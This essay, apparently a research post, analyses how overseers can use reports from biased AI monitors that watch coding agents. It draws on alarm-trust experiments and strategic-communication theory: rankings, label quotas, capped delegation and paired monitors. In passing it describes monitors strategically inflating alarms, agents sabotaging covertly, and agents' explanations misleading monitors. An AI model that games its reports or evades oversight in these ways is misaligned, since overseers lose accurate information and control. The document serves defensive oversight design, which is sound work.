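People can recognise the better strategy even when they don't use it. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people matched even with money at stake and no pattern to exploit. Many of the matchers rated the alternative, always choosing the likelier outcome, as superior once the researchers described it. The matchers also scored lower than the other participants on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. An overseer might therefore reduce matching by giving her reviewers an explicit rule, such as "open every flag at this level".

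People may also match partly to save effort, although matching isn't obviously a good way to do that. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later alarm experiment in which the few participants who responded to every alarm or to none said this left them the most attention for their main task.

Matching can even help the overseer if the monitor's bias is strategic. Take the earlier monitor with a threshold of 0.2 and an overseer with a threshold of 0.5. If she follows every flag, the flags are worth 0.080 per session to her. Suppose instead that she matches her response rate to the share of flags that prove real, and that the monitor plans far enough ahead to take this into account. Every weak flag now makes her less likely to act on the strong ones, so the monitor does best by flagging only above about 0.41.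 Its flags are then worth about 0.085 to her, slightly more than if she followed them all. If the monitor's threshold were fixed at 0.2, matching would reduce their value to 0.048.

### Following alarms and trusting silence

A biased monitor's alarms and its silence deserve different amounts of trust, so Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, separated two responses. *Compliance* means acting on an alarm, and *reliance* means carrying on as normal when there is none. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right. If a monitor raised alarms too readily but never missed a problem, people would then hesitate over its alarms but trust its silence completely.

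*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people treat the two separately. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went outside its safe range and they had to press a key. One group worked without help. The others had an automated voice alarm that either was perfect, gave 32 false alarms but no misses, or missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. Students with an alarm learned beforehand whether it was imperfect and, if so, whether it erred toward false alarms or misses.

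| Alarm | Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | Seconds to respond to a correctly signalled failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (same failures, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Students with the reticent alarm behaved much as the theory recommends. They knew it was always right when it sounded, and they responded as fast as students with the perfect alarm. They also watched the gauge themselves, and accepted the alarm's silence in only 5 per cent of the cases where it had missed a failure.

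The alarm-prone version hurt performance more. Students using it took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they wrongly agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms, and they detected failures less well than students with no alarm. They also tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials where the alarm stayed silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded.

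Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people stop trusting the whole system. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that people may have looked at the gauge early so they could judge the next alarm faster. This seems plausible because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Reviewers have much less reason to prepare for the next flag when a monitor flags 5 per cent of sessions.

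In the coding example, only about 1 in 19,000 sessions without an alarm is harmful. An overseer who has seen many false alarms may also start to doubt the monitor's silence and spend time rechecking the sessions that need it least. When a monitor raises too few alarms, the sessions without one are worth checking, but there are far too many to check. The students could catch 95 per cent of the missed failures because they had only one gauge to watch.

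### Drivers who don't fit the pattern

Recent driving experiments suggest that the effect of false alarms is less regular. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), drivers watched short dashcam clips and pressed a key when they noticed a hazard. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard and beeps announced 80 per cent of the hazards, so the system missed some but never gave a false alarm. Drivers responded faster with a beep, even when it came a tenth of a second late. The earliest beeps saved them about four tenths of a second.

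In the second experiment, half of the clips were harmless. For one group of drivers, 80 per cent of the beeps were correct, and for the other, only 50 per cent were. If people matched their responses to reliability, the first group should have used the beeps more. Neither group became faster or more accurate at detecting hazards, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect over a small one.

Song and Wolfe suspect that drivers tolerate only a limited number of false alarms in a session, whatever share of the total they make up. Drivers in their experiment heard at least 20, while drivers in several simulator studies heard no more than eight and continued to respond. But the drivers in Song and Wolfe's experiment also needed little help, since they located 93 per cent of hazards correctly. A driver loses nothing by ignoring a beep about something already in plain view. A person who reads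 a long agent log may need the monitor more, so we can infer little from this experiment about whether a similar number of false flags would make that person start ignoring the monitor.

They also distinguish false alarms from *unnecessary* ones, where no danger follows but the driver can see why the system reacted. Drivers tolerate unnecessary alarms better than false ones. An overseer might likewise tolerate an alarm about a harmless session if the monitor raised it for an understandable reason, such as an agent reading a password file, though the reason would have to be genuine.

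The order of true and false alarms can matter as well as their number. Weibull and colleagues had 80 people drive in a simulator that warned them three times of an approaching ambulance or police car. One warning was false, either the first or the second. Drivers whose first warning was true delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.6 seconds, while those whose first warning was false delayed the first real vehicle by 8.5 seconds. The third warning was true for everyone. By then both groups had received one true and one false warning, and their delays were similar, at 3.6 and 4.0 seconds.

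A single early false alarm therefore had a large effect, but one correct alarm mostly removed it. New reviewers of an alarm-prone AI monitor would wait much longer for a correct alarm. If 1 flag in 54 is real, a reviewer's first ten flags have an 83 per cent chance of all being false. An overseer could warn new reviewers to expect a long run of false alarms at first, which might help.

### Does it help to tell people the bias?

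The most direct test is a study of naval mine detection, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021). Seventy people, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. In some blocks of trials, a computer aid drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. The aid had two settings that differed only in bias. Both classified 83 per cent of images correctly and had a d′ of 2.0.

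| Setting | False alarms, of 50 images without a mine | Misses, of 50 images with a mine | Chance of a mine after an alarm | Chance of a mine after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 | 87% | 20% |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 | 79% | 12% |

All participants used both settings, in varying order. Before each block, half were told which setting was on and what false-alarm rate to expect. The others were told only that the aid was imperfect and that its settings could change.

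The uninformed group picked up the aid's bias. When the aid raised more alarms, they also reported more mines, although mines had not become more common. Their criterion c, which is lower when people are readier to report a mine, fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's criterion barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. On this point, disclosure did what an overseer would hope for, since it stopped people from passing on the monitor's bias.

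Knowing about the setting did not make participants significantly better at telling mines from harmless objects. Both groups were right in about 81 or 82 per cent of images with the aid, compared with 84 per cent in an earlier block without it, after some practice. With the high false-alarm setting, their sensitivity was significantly lower than in that unaided block, whether or not they knew about the setting. The informed participants corrected their average tendency but not their individual judgements, much as the overseer in the earlier arithmetic could correct a total without learning which flags were false.

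Knowing the false-alarm rate also raised people's trust in the aid under both settings, but it did not make them more accurate. Neither group trusted the high false-alarm setting less than the low one. An overseer could therefore be misled if she takes her reviewers' trust as a sign that they are using the monitor well.

The test may understate how much a better explanation could help. As the table shows, the two settings differed only modestly in what an alarm meant, so people had little to gain from treating them differently. The explanation was also poor. It gave the false alarm rate as 24 or 12 per cent "of the trials", but those were the rates among images without a mine, and the rates across all trials were half as high. The printed script also pairs the higher setting with fewer detected mines instead of more, though that may be a misprint.

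Knocton and colleagues suggest telling people how often an alarm is right, because people seem to respond more to that than to an error rate. In the coding example, "this monitor has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate" and "53 of every 54 flags are false" describe the same monitor. The reviewer doesn't have to do any arithmetic to use the second description, but the overseer can provide it only if she knows the base rate.

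Knowing the bias did not lead to ideal behaviour in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues either. All of their students knew which way their alarm erred. Those whose alarm was biased toward silence used this knowledge well, but those whose alarm was biased toward sounding still didn't relax when it was silent. The experiment had no uninformed group, so it can't show how much telling the students helped.

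Practice with feedback may work better than a description. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones. Working alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.8. They then worked with an unbiased aid that was either better than they were (2.6) or worse (1.05). Half the students learned after each decision whether it was right.

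With the better aid, students who got feedback reached 2.5, and those who didn't reached 2.0. Even the group with feedback would have done slightly better by just obeying the aid. With the worse aid, students dropped to 1.6 whether or not they got feedback, so they would have done better to ignore it. Students gave some weight to both aids, but too little to the better one. Wiczorek and Meyer think people treat such an aid as a teammate and feel that both should contribute.

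If an overseer asks reviewers to "take the monitor's bias into account", the reviewers will probably make the same compromise. They will move part of the way toward the correct response but stop short of following every flag or none, even when the arithmetic shows that one of these is correct.

### Graded warnings

A warning can instead include a probability, so the person who receives it doesn't have to work out what the warning means. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, using a task about icy roads. Over a series of trials, people saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature, received advice from a decision aid, and chose whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk leaving them untreated.

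LeClerc and Joslyn studied how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions. They found that warnings were most effective when they included a probability, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The theory of cost thresholds would predict this, because towns with different thresholds can use the same forecast without guessing which threshold the forecaster applied.

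Grounds (2016) notes in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* that people in earlier studies made better weather decisions with probabilities, but that some people may be less able than others to use them. An overseer with a small team could test whether this is true of her own reviewers.

Simple grades may also help. Song and Wolfe describe a driving-simulator study in which alerts that grew stronger with urgency led to fewer inappropriate reactions than all-or-nothing alerts did, and drivers trusted them more. The study tested only distracted drivers and one hazard, a braking car in front. Wiczorek and Meyer also recommend alarms that show how likely they are to be correct. They cite an experiment in which people followed the alarms that were more likely to be correct and checked the less certain ones themselves, which uses limited attention better than responding to a random share of identical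 alarms.

Grades stop helping if most flags receive the same one, as can happen with the bunched or strategically inflated scores described earlier.

People can also follow a report too readily. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed an automated adviser's correct advice 75 per cent of the time and its faulty advice 68 per cent of the time, so they could hardly tell good advice from bad. Their trust in the adviser accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in how often they followed it. Asking reviewers how much they trust a monitor is therefore a weak substitute for recording what they do with its reports.

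How a monitor's report is presented can change how much people rely on it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* examined how people search for tumours with the help of computer-drawn marks. People missed far fewer tumours when a mark surrounded them, and raised more false alarms when a mark was wrong. They missed 21 per cent of tumours with one way of presenting the marks and 32 per cent with another, and the first did not lead to more false alarms. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but neither method required a more accurate computer.

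### People who review AI agents

None of these experiments had people read the records of AI agents, and several differences affect how well the results apply to that task. The most important is probably how rare harm is. Failures, mines and faulty products occurred in half of the trials in the experiments by Dixon, Knocton, Wiczorek and their colleagues. In the coding example, only 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, and only 1 in 54 flagged sessions is. Song and Wolfe note that people who search medical images or luggage miss more targets when targets are rare. Even if reviewers opened every flagged session, which the arithmetic supports, they could still fail to recognise some of the harmful ones.

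Reviewers of AI agents will usually get poorer feedback, too. The students in the gauge experiment learned after every trial whether they had been right, but a reviewer who dismisses a flag on a well-hidden act of sabotage may never learn that the flag was correct. Feedback helped people use the better aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's study, so without it reviewers may be slow to realize that a monitor deserves more weight than they give it.

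Doctors often override an alert correctly because they have information about the patient that the software lacks. A reviewer of an unfamiliar coding session may have less information than the monitor. Reviewers also read the agent's own explanation of its actions. Such explanations have misled AI monitors and could mislead people in the same way. A high override rate would therefore be harder to justify among these reviewers than among doctors.

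In other respects, dedicated reviewers are better placed than doctors or drivers, because handling alarms is their job rather than an interruption to more important work. They can also receive far fewer alarms. The clinicians in New York each received about 5,000 reminders and drug warnings a year, or roughly 20 per working day. OpenAI's monitor of its internal agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months for the whole company, or around 10 per working day. Overload seems unlikely at that rate, but a monitor with the false-alarm rates that researchers use in tests would produce far more alerts.

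Reviewers' skill only partly determines the outcome. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, reviewed research on digital systems in nursing and concluded that individual competence could not make up for poor usability, too few staff, weak training or unclear accountability. They also recommend measuring software alerts separately from bedside monitor alarms, because the two call for different responses. An AI company would have a similar reason to measure flags that block an agent at work separately from flags that wait in a queue.

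Much of the correction can be made without the reviewers. If the bias is constant and the monitor gives usable scores, the overseer can rescale them, set the cut-off in software and show reviewers only the cases above it, with the corrected probability attached. Reviewers then have to judge only the session, not the monitor. If the monitor gives only flags, the software can still attach the figure of 1 in 54, and the overseer can decide in advance whether reviewers will open all of them or none. The experiments give good reason not to let reviewers make that decision flag by flag.

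## Which ways of using reports recover lost information?

An overseer can correct for a monitor's bias by rescaling its scores or setting the cut-off in software, but only while the bias stays constant. If the monitor adapts to her, she has to change how she collects its reports or what she does with them. Until now she has asked about one session at a time, made every decision herself and received reports from a single monitor over a noiseless channel. She can change any of these without changing the monitor's objective.

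### Asking for a ranking

Suppose two monitors read the same four sessions and assign them harm probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.2 would flag three sessions, and one with a threshold of 0.5 would flag two. If the overseer instead says she will review exactly two sessions and asks each monitor which two, both choose the sessions rated 0.9 and 0.6.

The threshold drops out of the monitor's calculation. By its own weighting, a monitor with threshold m gains p − m from each investigation, so two investigations are worth

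p₁ + p₂ − 2m

The last term is the same whichever two sessions the monitor names, so the monitor does best by naming the two with the highest probabilities. It can rank a harmless session higher only by ranking a more harmful one lower.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, prove a general version of this. In their example, a professor recommends students to an employer. Nobody believes her if she calls every student excellent, but she can credibly rank one student above another, because a ranking contains bad news as well as good. The result mainly requires that both sides want a stronger response to a more serious case. They can disagree by any amount about how strong the response should be.

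In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that even an expert whose preferences don't depend on the facts, such as one who always wants the strongest response, can make credible comparisons. The monitor discussed earlier, which earned the same reward for every investigation, had nothing useful to report. But if the overseer will carry out two investigations whatever the monitor says, it loses nothing by naming the two worst sessions. It gains nothing either, so the overseer would be relying on the monitor's training in honesty to make it name them.

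We can work out what a ranking is worth in the earlier example, where all probabilities are equally common and the overseer's threshold is 0.5. Exact probabilities were worth 0.125 per session to her, and flags from the monitor with a threshold of 0.2 were worth 0.080. If she takes sessions in batches of N and reviews the half that the monitor ranks highest, she gets

0.125 × N / (N + 1)

That is 0.083 for batches of two, 0.100 for batches of four and 0.124 for batches of a hundred. An overseer with a threshold of 0.7 ignored all of this monitor's flags. She would recover about four fifths of the benefit she would get from exact probabilities if she asked for the worst three sessions in every ten.

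Rankings also help when the overseer can choose a response of any strength. In the uniform model, a full ranking of N sessions leaves an average variance of 1/(6(N + 1)) in each session's seriousness, whatever the monitor's bias. A monitor with a bias of 0.12 left a variance of 0.035 when it reported on sessions one by one. Ranking four sessions reduces this to 0.033, and ranking a hundred reduces it to below 0.002. One-by-one reports leave less variance when the bias is small, so at a bias of 0.04 a ranking must cover at least twelve sessions to improve on them.

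In the coding example, the overseer with the 99-to-1 weighting could ask for the roughly 1,020 most suspicious of the 100,000 sessions. She would catch about 83 of the 100 harmful ones, and her loss would be equivalent to about 2,660 false alarms, compared with 5,490 when she relies on the alarm-prone monitor's flags. She would get the same list from the reticent monitor, provided both monitors can tell harmful sessions from harmless ones equally well.

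The overseer has to set the exact number of sessions to be named. If she offered to review *up to* two of the four, a monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would name only one. An alarm-prone monitor has the opposite incentive, to declare ties. If the professor has three students whose expected abilities, once ranked, are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and an employer hires anyone above 0.6, a full ranking gets one student a job. If the professor says only that two of them are better than the third, those two average 0.625 and both get jobs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this may be why some elite business schools withhold grades from employers. An overseer can prevent a monitor from doing the same by refusing to accept ties.

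Designs for supervising untrusted AI agents often ration human review, usually because reviewers' time is scarce. The theory gives a second reason to ration it, which would apply even if the overseer had plenty of staff.

### Rationing labels

A quota on reviews is a special case of a more general method. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with a vote between two people. Each would claim to feel strongly about every question, so a tie can't be broken in favor of whoever cares more. If they vote on two questions together and may claim a strong preference on only one, the claim becomes informative, because each person wants to use it on the question that matters more to them.

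An overseer with many decisions to make can give each participant a budget of reports that matches the known distribution of true cases. For example, if she knows that 5 per cent of sessions are severe, she could give her monitor 400 sessions and require exactly 20 "severe" labels. She then responds to each label as if it were true.

The budget will sometimes force the monitor to mislabel a session, since a particular batch of 400 might contain 16 severe sessions or 24. The share of forced errors is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sessions. The typical mismatch is about 4 sessions in this batch of 400, or 1 per cent, and would be about 44 in a batch of 40,000, or 0.1 per cent. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one bound in the 2007 paper but confirmed that the share of lies approaches zero as the number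 of problems grows.

The budget can also cover a period of time, such as a week, which suits a monitor that has to report on each session as it finishes. Once the monitor has used up its "severe" labels for the week, it can't issue any more until the next week. A monitor that plans ahead will save them for the worst sessions. It could still run out on Thursday and have to label a severe attack on Friday as mild, so an overseer would want another way for it to report emergencies. Any such exception would also give the monitor a way around the budget.

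The assumptions that the overseer knows the true distribution and that the cases are independent are demanding for a monitor. The main theorem also assumes that each participant knows only their own preferences, and it shows that every equilibrium then ends up close to the truthful outcome. But a monitor knows something that affects the overseer's interests as well as its own. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that an approximately truthful equilibrium still exists in that case, but that in some settings there may be others that are far from truthful.

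### When the whole batch is bad

A ranking contains no information about what the whole batch has in common. Chakraborty and Harbaugh illustrate this with an analyst who thinks each stock's value is the sum of a market-wide factor and a company-specific one. With enough stocks, the analyst's ranking reveals all of the company factors but nothing about the market factor.

For an overseer, the market-wide factor could be a new version of a coding agent that misbehaves in most of its sessions. Four sessions with probabilities of being harmful of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 produce the same ranking as four with 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If she has only the top two reviewed in each case, she leaves the sessions at 0.9 and 0.85 in the first group unreviewed. She might notice that both reviewed sessions were bad, but that information comes from her reviewers, not the monitor. A label budget has the same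 weakness, since a monitor limited to 20 "severe" labels can't report that 200 sessions are severe.

She can get some of this information back by having the monitor rank sessions from different weeks or different agents together, so that sessions from a bad week fill the top of the list. She could also mix in old sessions whose seriousness she already knows and see where the new ones rank among them. That works only if the monitor can't recognise the old sessions. If it can, an alarm-prone monitor will rank the new ones above them to make the batch look worse.

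Rankings also fail when the monitor weights kinds of harm differently from the overseer. Suppose the overseer thinks a missed data leak and missed insecure code are equally bad, but the monitor treats a missed leak as three times as bad. She has time to review one of two sessions. The first has a 60 per cent chance of containing insecure code, and the second has a 30 per cent chance of containing a leak. She would want to review the first, but the monitor ranks the second higher.

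If she knows about the factor of three, she can infer from the monitor's answer that a leak is more than a third as likely as insecure code, which is true and sometimes useful. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that such adjusted comparisons stay credible when the asymmetry is small but often lose credibility when it is large. Comparisons within one kind of harm remain credible, so she could ask for separate lists of suspected leaks and suspected insecure code. She would then have to decide how many of each to review, and she couldn't rely on the monitor to judge which list was worse that week.

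### Letting the monitor act

An overseer could also stop asking for reports and let the monitor choose the response. Some monitors can already block an agent's action as it happens. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this kind of delegation with listening to advice and finds that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

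In the uniform model, a monitor with a bias of 0.12 that controls the response makes it 0.12 too strong every time, so the overseer's loss is 0.12², or 0.0144. (If no response can exceed 1, the loss is slightly lower, at about 0.013.) When she listened to the same monitor and chose the response herself, her loss was 0.035, because her responses were right on average but each relied on one of only two coarse reports. A monitor that controls the response has nobody to mislead, so it uses all its information.

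Her loss from delegating is b², which stays below the 0.083 she would lose with no monitor until b reaches about 0.29. The monitor's reports stop carrying information at a smaller bias, 0.25. In this model she should therefore never rely on the reports alone. She does better to hand over the decision when the bias is below about 0.29 and to ignore the monitor when it is larger.

She can do better still by limiting what it may do. Suppose it can choose any response up to a cap of 0.88. For sessions with a seriousness above 0.76 it would like to go further, so all of these get 0.88, which is also their average seriousness. Below 0.76 the monitor overreacts by 0.12 as before. Her loss falls to 0.0121. In general the best cap is 1 − b, which leaves a loss of

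b² − (4/3)b³

For any bias below one half, this loss is smaller than the loss from ignoring the monitor. No other set of permitted responses does better in this model. In practice, the cap might mean that the monitor can pause an agent but can't shut it down or delete its work.

The overseer has to leave the monitor's choices alone, which may be hard. When it chooses a response of 0.50, she can work out that the session's seriousness is 0.38, and she will be tempted to reduce the response. If the monitor accounts for this, it will choose a higher figure to begin with, and its reports will be inflated as before. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

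When the only choice is whether to investigate, delegating to the monitor gains nothing, since it has the same result as following every flag. Garfagnini and colleagues show that when the bias is too large for the flags to be worth following, delegating is worse than ignoring the monitor. The overseer with a threshold of 0.7 gains nothing by ignoring the monitor with a threshold of 0.2, but she would lose 0.08 per session by letting it investigate any session it selected. They also find that a decision-maker with her own evidence does strictly better by listening to reports than by delegating, because she can weigh a graded report against what she already knows. A quota is a more useful limit here, because if the overseer let the monitor pause any 1,020 of the 100,000 coding sessions, it would select the same ones she would.

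Misjudging the bias leads to large losses. Suppose the overseer believes that the bias is 0.12 when it is really 0.4. If she delegates without a cap, she loses 0.16, nearly twice what she would lose with no monitor. With the cap of 0.88, she loses 0.099. If she only listens to reports, the monitor calls every session "serious", she responds with 0.63 each time, and she loses 0.100. The record would eventually reveal the larger bias in each case, because the monitor would never report a mild session when she listens and never choose a response below 0.4 when she delegates. But she can change how she reads a report much more easily than she can undo a response.

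The case for delegating is even weaker if she doesn't know which way the bias goes. With the earlier monitor, whose bias was 0.3 in one direction or the other, using its reports left her with a loss of 0.058. Delegating the decision would raise her loss to 0.09, which is more than she would lose by ignoring the monitor. Garfagnini and colleagues cite Ottaviani's result that taking advice is better than delegating when the adviser's bias is uncertain. They also cite later work showing that either can be better, even for small biases, if the adviser sees only part of what matters. This applies to a monitor that reads an agent's logs but has no information about what the company is using the agent for.

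### Two monitors that lean in opposite directions

A second monitor can show the overseer which of the first monitor's alarms overstate the risk. Suppose both monitors assess probabilities correctly, but one flags sessions above 0.2 and the other flags those above 0.8. Their flags divide the sessions into three groups.

| Flags | Probability of harm | Average | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
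| Both monitors | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Only the alarm-prone one | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Neither | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% |

A second monitor doesn't help an overseer with a threshold of 0.5 who can only investigate or do nothing. The disputed sessions have an average probability of exactly 0.5, so she gains nothing by investigating them, and the flags are worth 0.080 to her, the same as with either monitor alone. The second monitor does help if she can respond to the disputed sessions with something that takes less work than an investigation. With the quick look described earlier, she falls only 0.001 per session short of what exact probabilities would give her, compared with 0.016 with either monitor alone.

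The same is true in the coding example. If the alarm-prone and reticent monitors have the same evidence, they disagree on about 4,800 sessions, of which 28 are harmful. That rate, about 1 in 170, is too low to justify a full investigation of every disputed session for the overseer with the 99-to-1 weighting. If she takes a quick look at all of them and fully investigates the sessions that both monitors flag, her total loss is about 2,600, roughly the same as with a single monitor set to her own threshold. However, her reviewers may not be able to manage quick looks at 4,800 sessions.

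These figures assume that the monitors' thresholds are fixed. Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied strategic experts. *Strategic Communication Games* (Miura, 2012) describes their method, in which two experts with opposite biases know the same facts and report one after the other, and the decision-maker uses each report to check the other.

An overseer can recover lost information by using two monitors with opposite biases. Suppose a session's seriousness is 0.50, and the alarm-prone monitor has a bias of 0.12 while the reticent one has a bias of −0.12. The alarm-prone monitor reports first. The overseer accepts its figure unless the reticent monitor's figure is lower by at least 0.24, twice the size of the reticent monitor's bias. In that case, she accepts the reticent monitor's figure.

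The first monitor does best to report the truth, which here is 0.50. The second monitor prefers a response of 0.38, but after an honest report the highest figure it can get the overseer to accept is 0.26. That is as far from 0.38 as 0.50 is, so the second monitor gains nothing by objecting. If the first monitor instead reports 0.62, its own preferred response, the second can report 0.38 and get it. The response is then twice as far from 0.62 as it would have been after an honest report. Smaller exaggerations also leave the first monitor worse off, since a report of 0.55 leads to a response of 0.31.

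The method breaks down near the bottom of the scale. For a session of 0.10, the alarm-prone monitor can report 0.22, and the reticent monitor can't object because it would have to give a figure below zero. Miura notes that Krishna and Morgan found full disclosure impossible on a bounded scale. Since nearly all real sessions are harmless, this order of reporting fails for most of them. The overseer has to choose between this order and the reverse. If the reticent monitor reported first and the alarm-prone one could object, exaggeration about mild sessions would stop, but the reticent monitor could play down the most serious ones because the alarm-prone monitor can't object with a figure above 1.

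Experts with opposite biases may also agree with each other when there is more than one thing to decide. Miura's example is a debate about alcohol taxes. If the only question is the total, an expert who wants higher taxes and one who wants lower taxes can't agree. If they report on wine and whiskey separately, they might both support a low tax on wine and a high one on whiskey, at the decision-maker's expense. Two monitors that report separately on data leaks and insecure code could reach a similar compromise. Miura shows that a stricter rule for interpreting the reports can restore full disclosure in two dimensions, but only if the scale is unbounded and the experts' biases are opposed.

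In 2002, Battaglini proposed another method: asking each expert about a different dimension of the problem. According to Miura, this works on an unbounded scale unless the experts are biased in exactly the same direction, but it is fragile when one expert can see the other's report before answering.

All the monitors available to overseers may lean the same way, for example because every vendor worries about being blamed for a miss. McGee and Yang (2011), in *Cheap Talk with Two Senders and Complementary Information*, consider two advisers who each see a different part of the problem. For example, one monitor might know how much damage an agent could do with its access, another might know how suspicious its behaviour was, and the right response might depend on the product of the two. In their main model, the more one adviser reveals, the less reason the other has to distort. If both lean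 the same way and their reports would be informative, the decision-maker does best to let the less biased adviser decide after consulting the other. The advisers' preferences are closer to each other's than to hers, so they can speak more openly to each other. If their biases are opposed and neither is small, she does better to hear both and decide herself.

*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* models a decision-maker who can commit to an "element of surprise" in how she uses experts. It finds that a second expert can help even if it is as biased as the first or more so, and that she prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones.

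All of this assumes that the monitors understand the sessions. Two language models may also make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement much less informative. Suppose two monitors each have the 5 per cent error rates used earlier, and the overseer investigates only sessions that both flag. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 250 of the 99,900 harmless sessions and 90 of the 100 harmful ones, so more than 1 in 4 joint flags is correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will flag about 2,600 harmless sessions, and only 1 joint flag in 29 is correct. If they always make the same errors, 1 in 54 is correct, the same as with one monitor.

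Misses follow the same arithmetic. Independent monitors would both miss 1 harmful session in 400, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss about 1 in 38. An agent's explanation that persuades one monitor may well persuade another, and setting one monitor's threshold high and the other's low doesn't help with a session that both rate as harmless. An overseer can measure how much their misses overlap by running both monitors on labelled cases, and may prefer a weaker second monitor if it misses different sessions.

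### Noise and intermediaries

A strategic monitor's reports can sometimes give the overseer more information if some of them are lost. In an early example from the game theorist Roger Myerson, one player can send messages to another only by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. The receiver knows what an arriving pigeon means, but if none arrives, he can't tell whether it got lost or the sender never released it. In Myerson's game, this uncertainty lets the players communicate, which they couldn't do with a reliable messenger.

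*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) applies the idea to the Crawford–Sobel model. In that model, reports from a monitor with a bias of 0.25 carry no information over a clear channel. But if software between the monitor and the overseer randomly replaces one report in ten with "mild", and the overseer can't tell which ones were replaced, the monitor reports "mild" for sessions below one sixth and "serious" for the rest.

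A third of the "mild" reports that reach the overseer were "serious" until the software changed them, so the average seriousness behind "mild" is 0.25. The monitor's preferred response to a harmless session is also 0.25, so it reports that session as mild. Without the noise, the average behind "mild" would be about 0.08. That response would be much too weak for this monitor, so it would report every session as serious. The noise lowers the overseer's loss from 0.083 to 0.0625, even though the software changes a tenth of the "serious" reports to "mild".

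Blume and colleagues prove that the right amount of noise does as well as any neutral mediator, however the mediator filters or scrambles the reports. In the uniform model, the smallest loss any mediator can achieve is b(1 − b)/3, for a bias b of up to one half. The table compares this loss with those of the other arrangements.

| Bias b | Listening | Noise or a mediator, at best | Delegating | Delegating with the best cap |
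|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Noise reduces the overseer's loss by at most a quarter, and by that much only at a bias of 0.25. At a bias of 0.12, it reduces the loss by about 0.1%. Delegating with a cap is better at every bias in the table, so noise makes sense mainly for an overseer who can't let the monitor act or can't keep to a cap.

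The overseer also must not be able to find out which reports the software changed. If she can look up the originals, she will, and the monitor will go back to reporting everything as serious. After an accident, a company would also find it hard to explain why it had deliberately thrown away a tenth of its most serious alarms.

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* compares direct talk between two sides to using a mediator, who only makes recommendations, or an arbitrator, whose decisions both sides have agreed to accept. The mediator and the arbitrator should each hold back some of the information they receive, but only the mediator should add noise. Direct talk does as well as mediation if the conflict is small.

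A biased intermediary can still help the overseer. Dessein identifies cases where the decision-maker should hand the decision to someone other than the informed party. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.3, which is too large for its reports to be informative to the overseer. She could give the decision to a second AI system with a bias of 0.15, which listens to the monitor and then acts. The two systems' biases differ by only 0.15, so the monitor can credibly send the second system two different reports. The overseer's loss is 0.066, compared with 0.083 if she ignores the monitor and 0.090 if she lets it act. This arrangement requires her to know both systems' biases instead of just the monitor's.

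Making a monitor's information less precise can help more than making its reports less precise. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, shows that restricting the precision of an expert's information can make advice better than delegating to a perfectly informed expert, which reverses Dessein's result. Suppose a monitor with a bias of 0.12 learns only which quarter of the scale a session falls in. The averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.25 apart, so exaggerating by one quarter would put the response 0.13 above the monitor's target, while an honest report leaves it 0.12 below. The monitor therefore reports honestly, and the overseer's loss is about 0.005, less than half the 0.012 from delegating with a cap.

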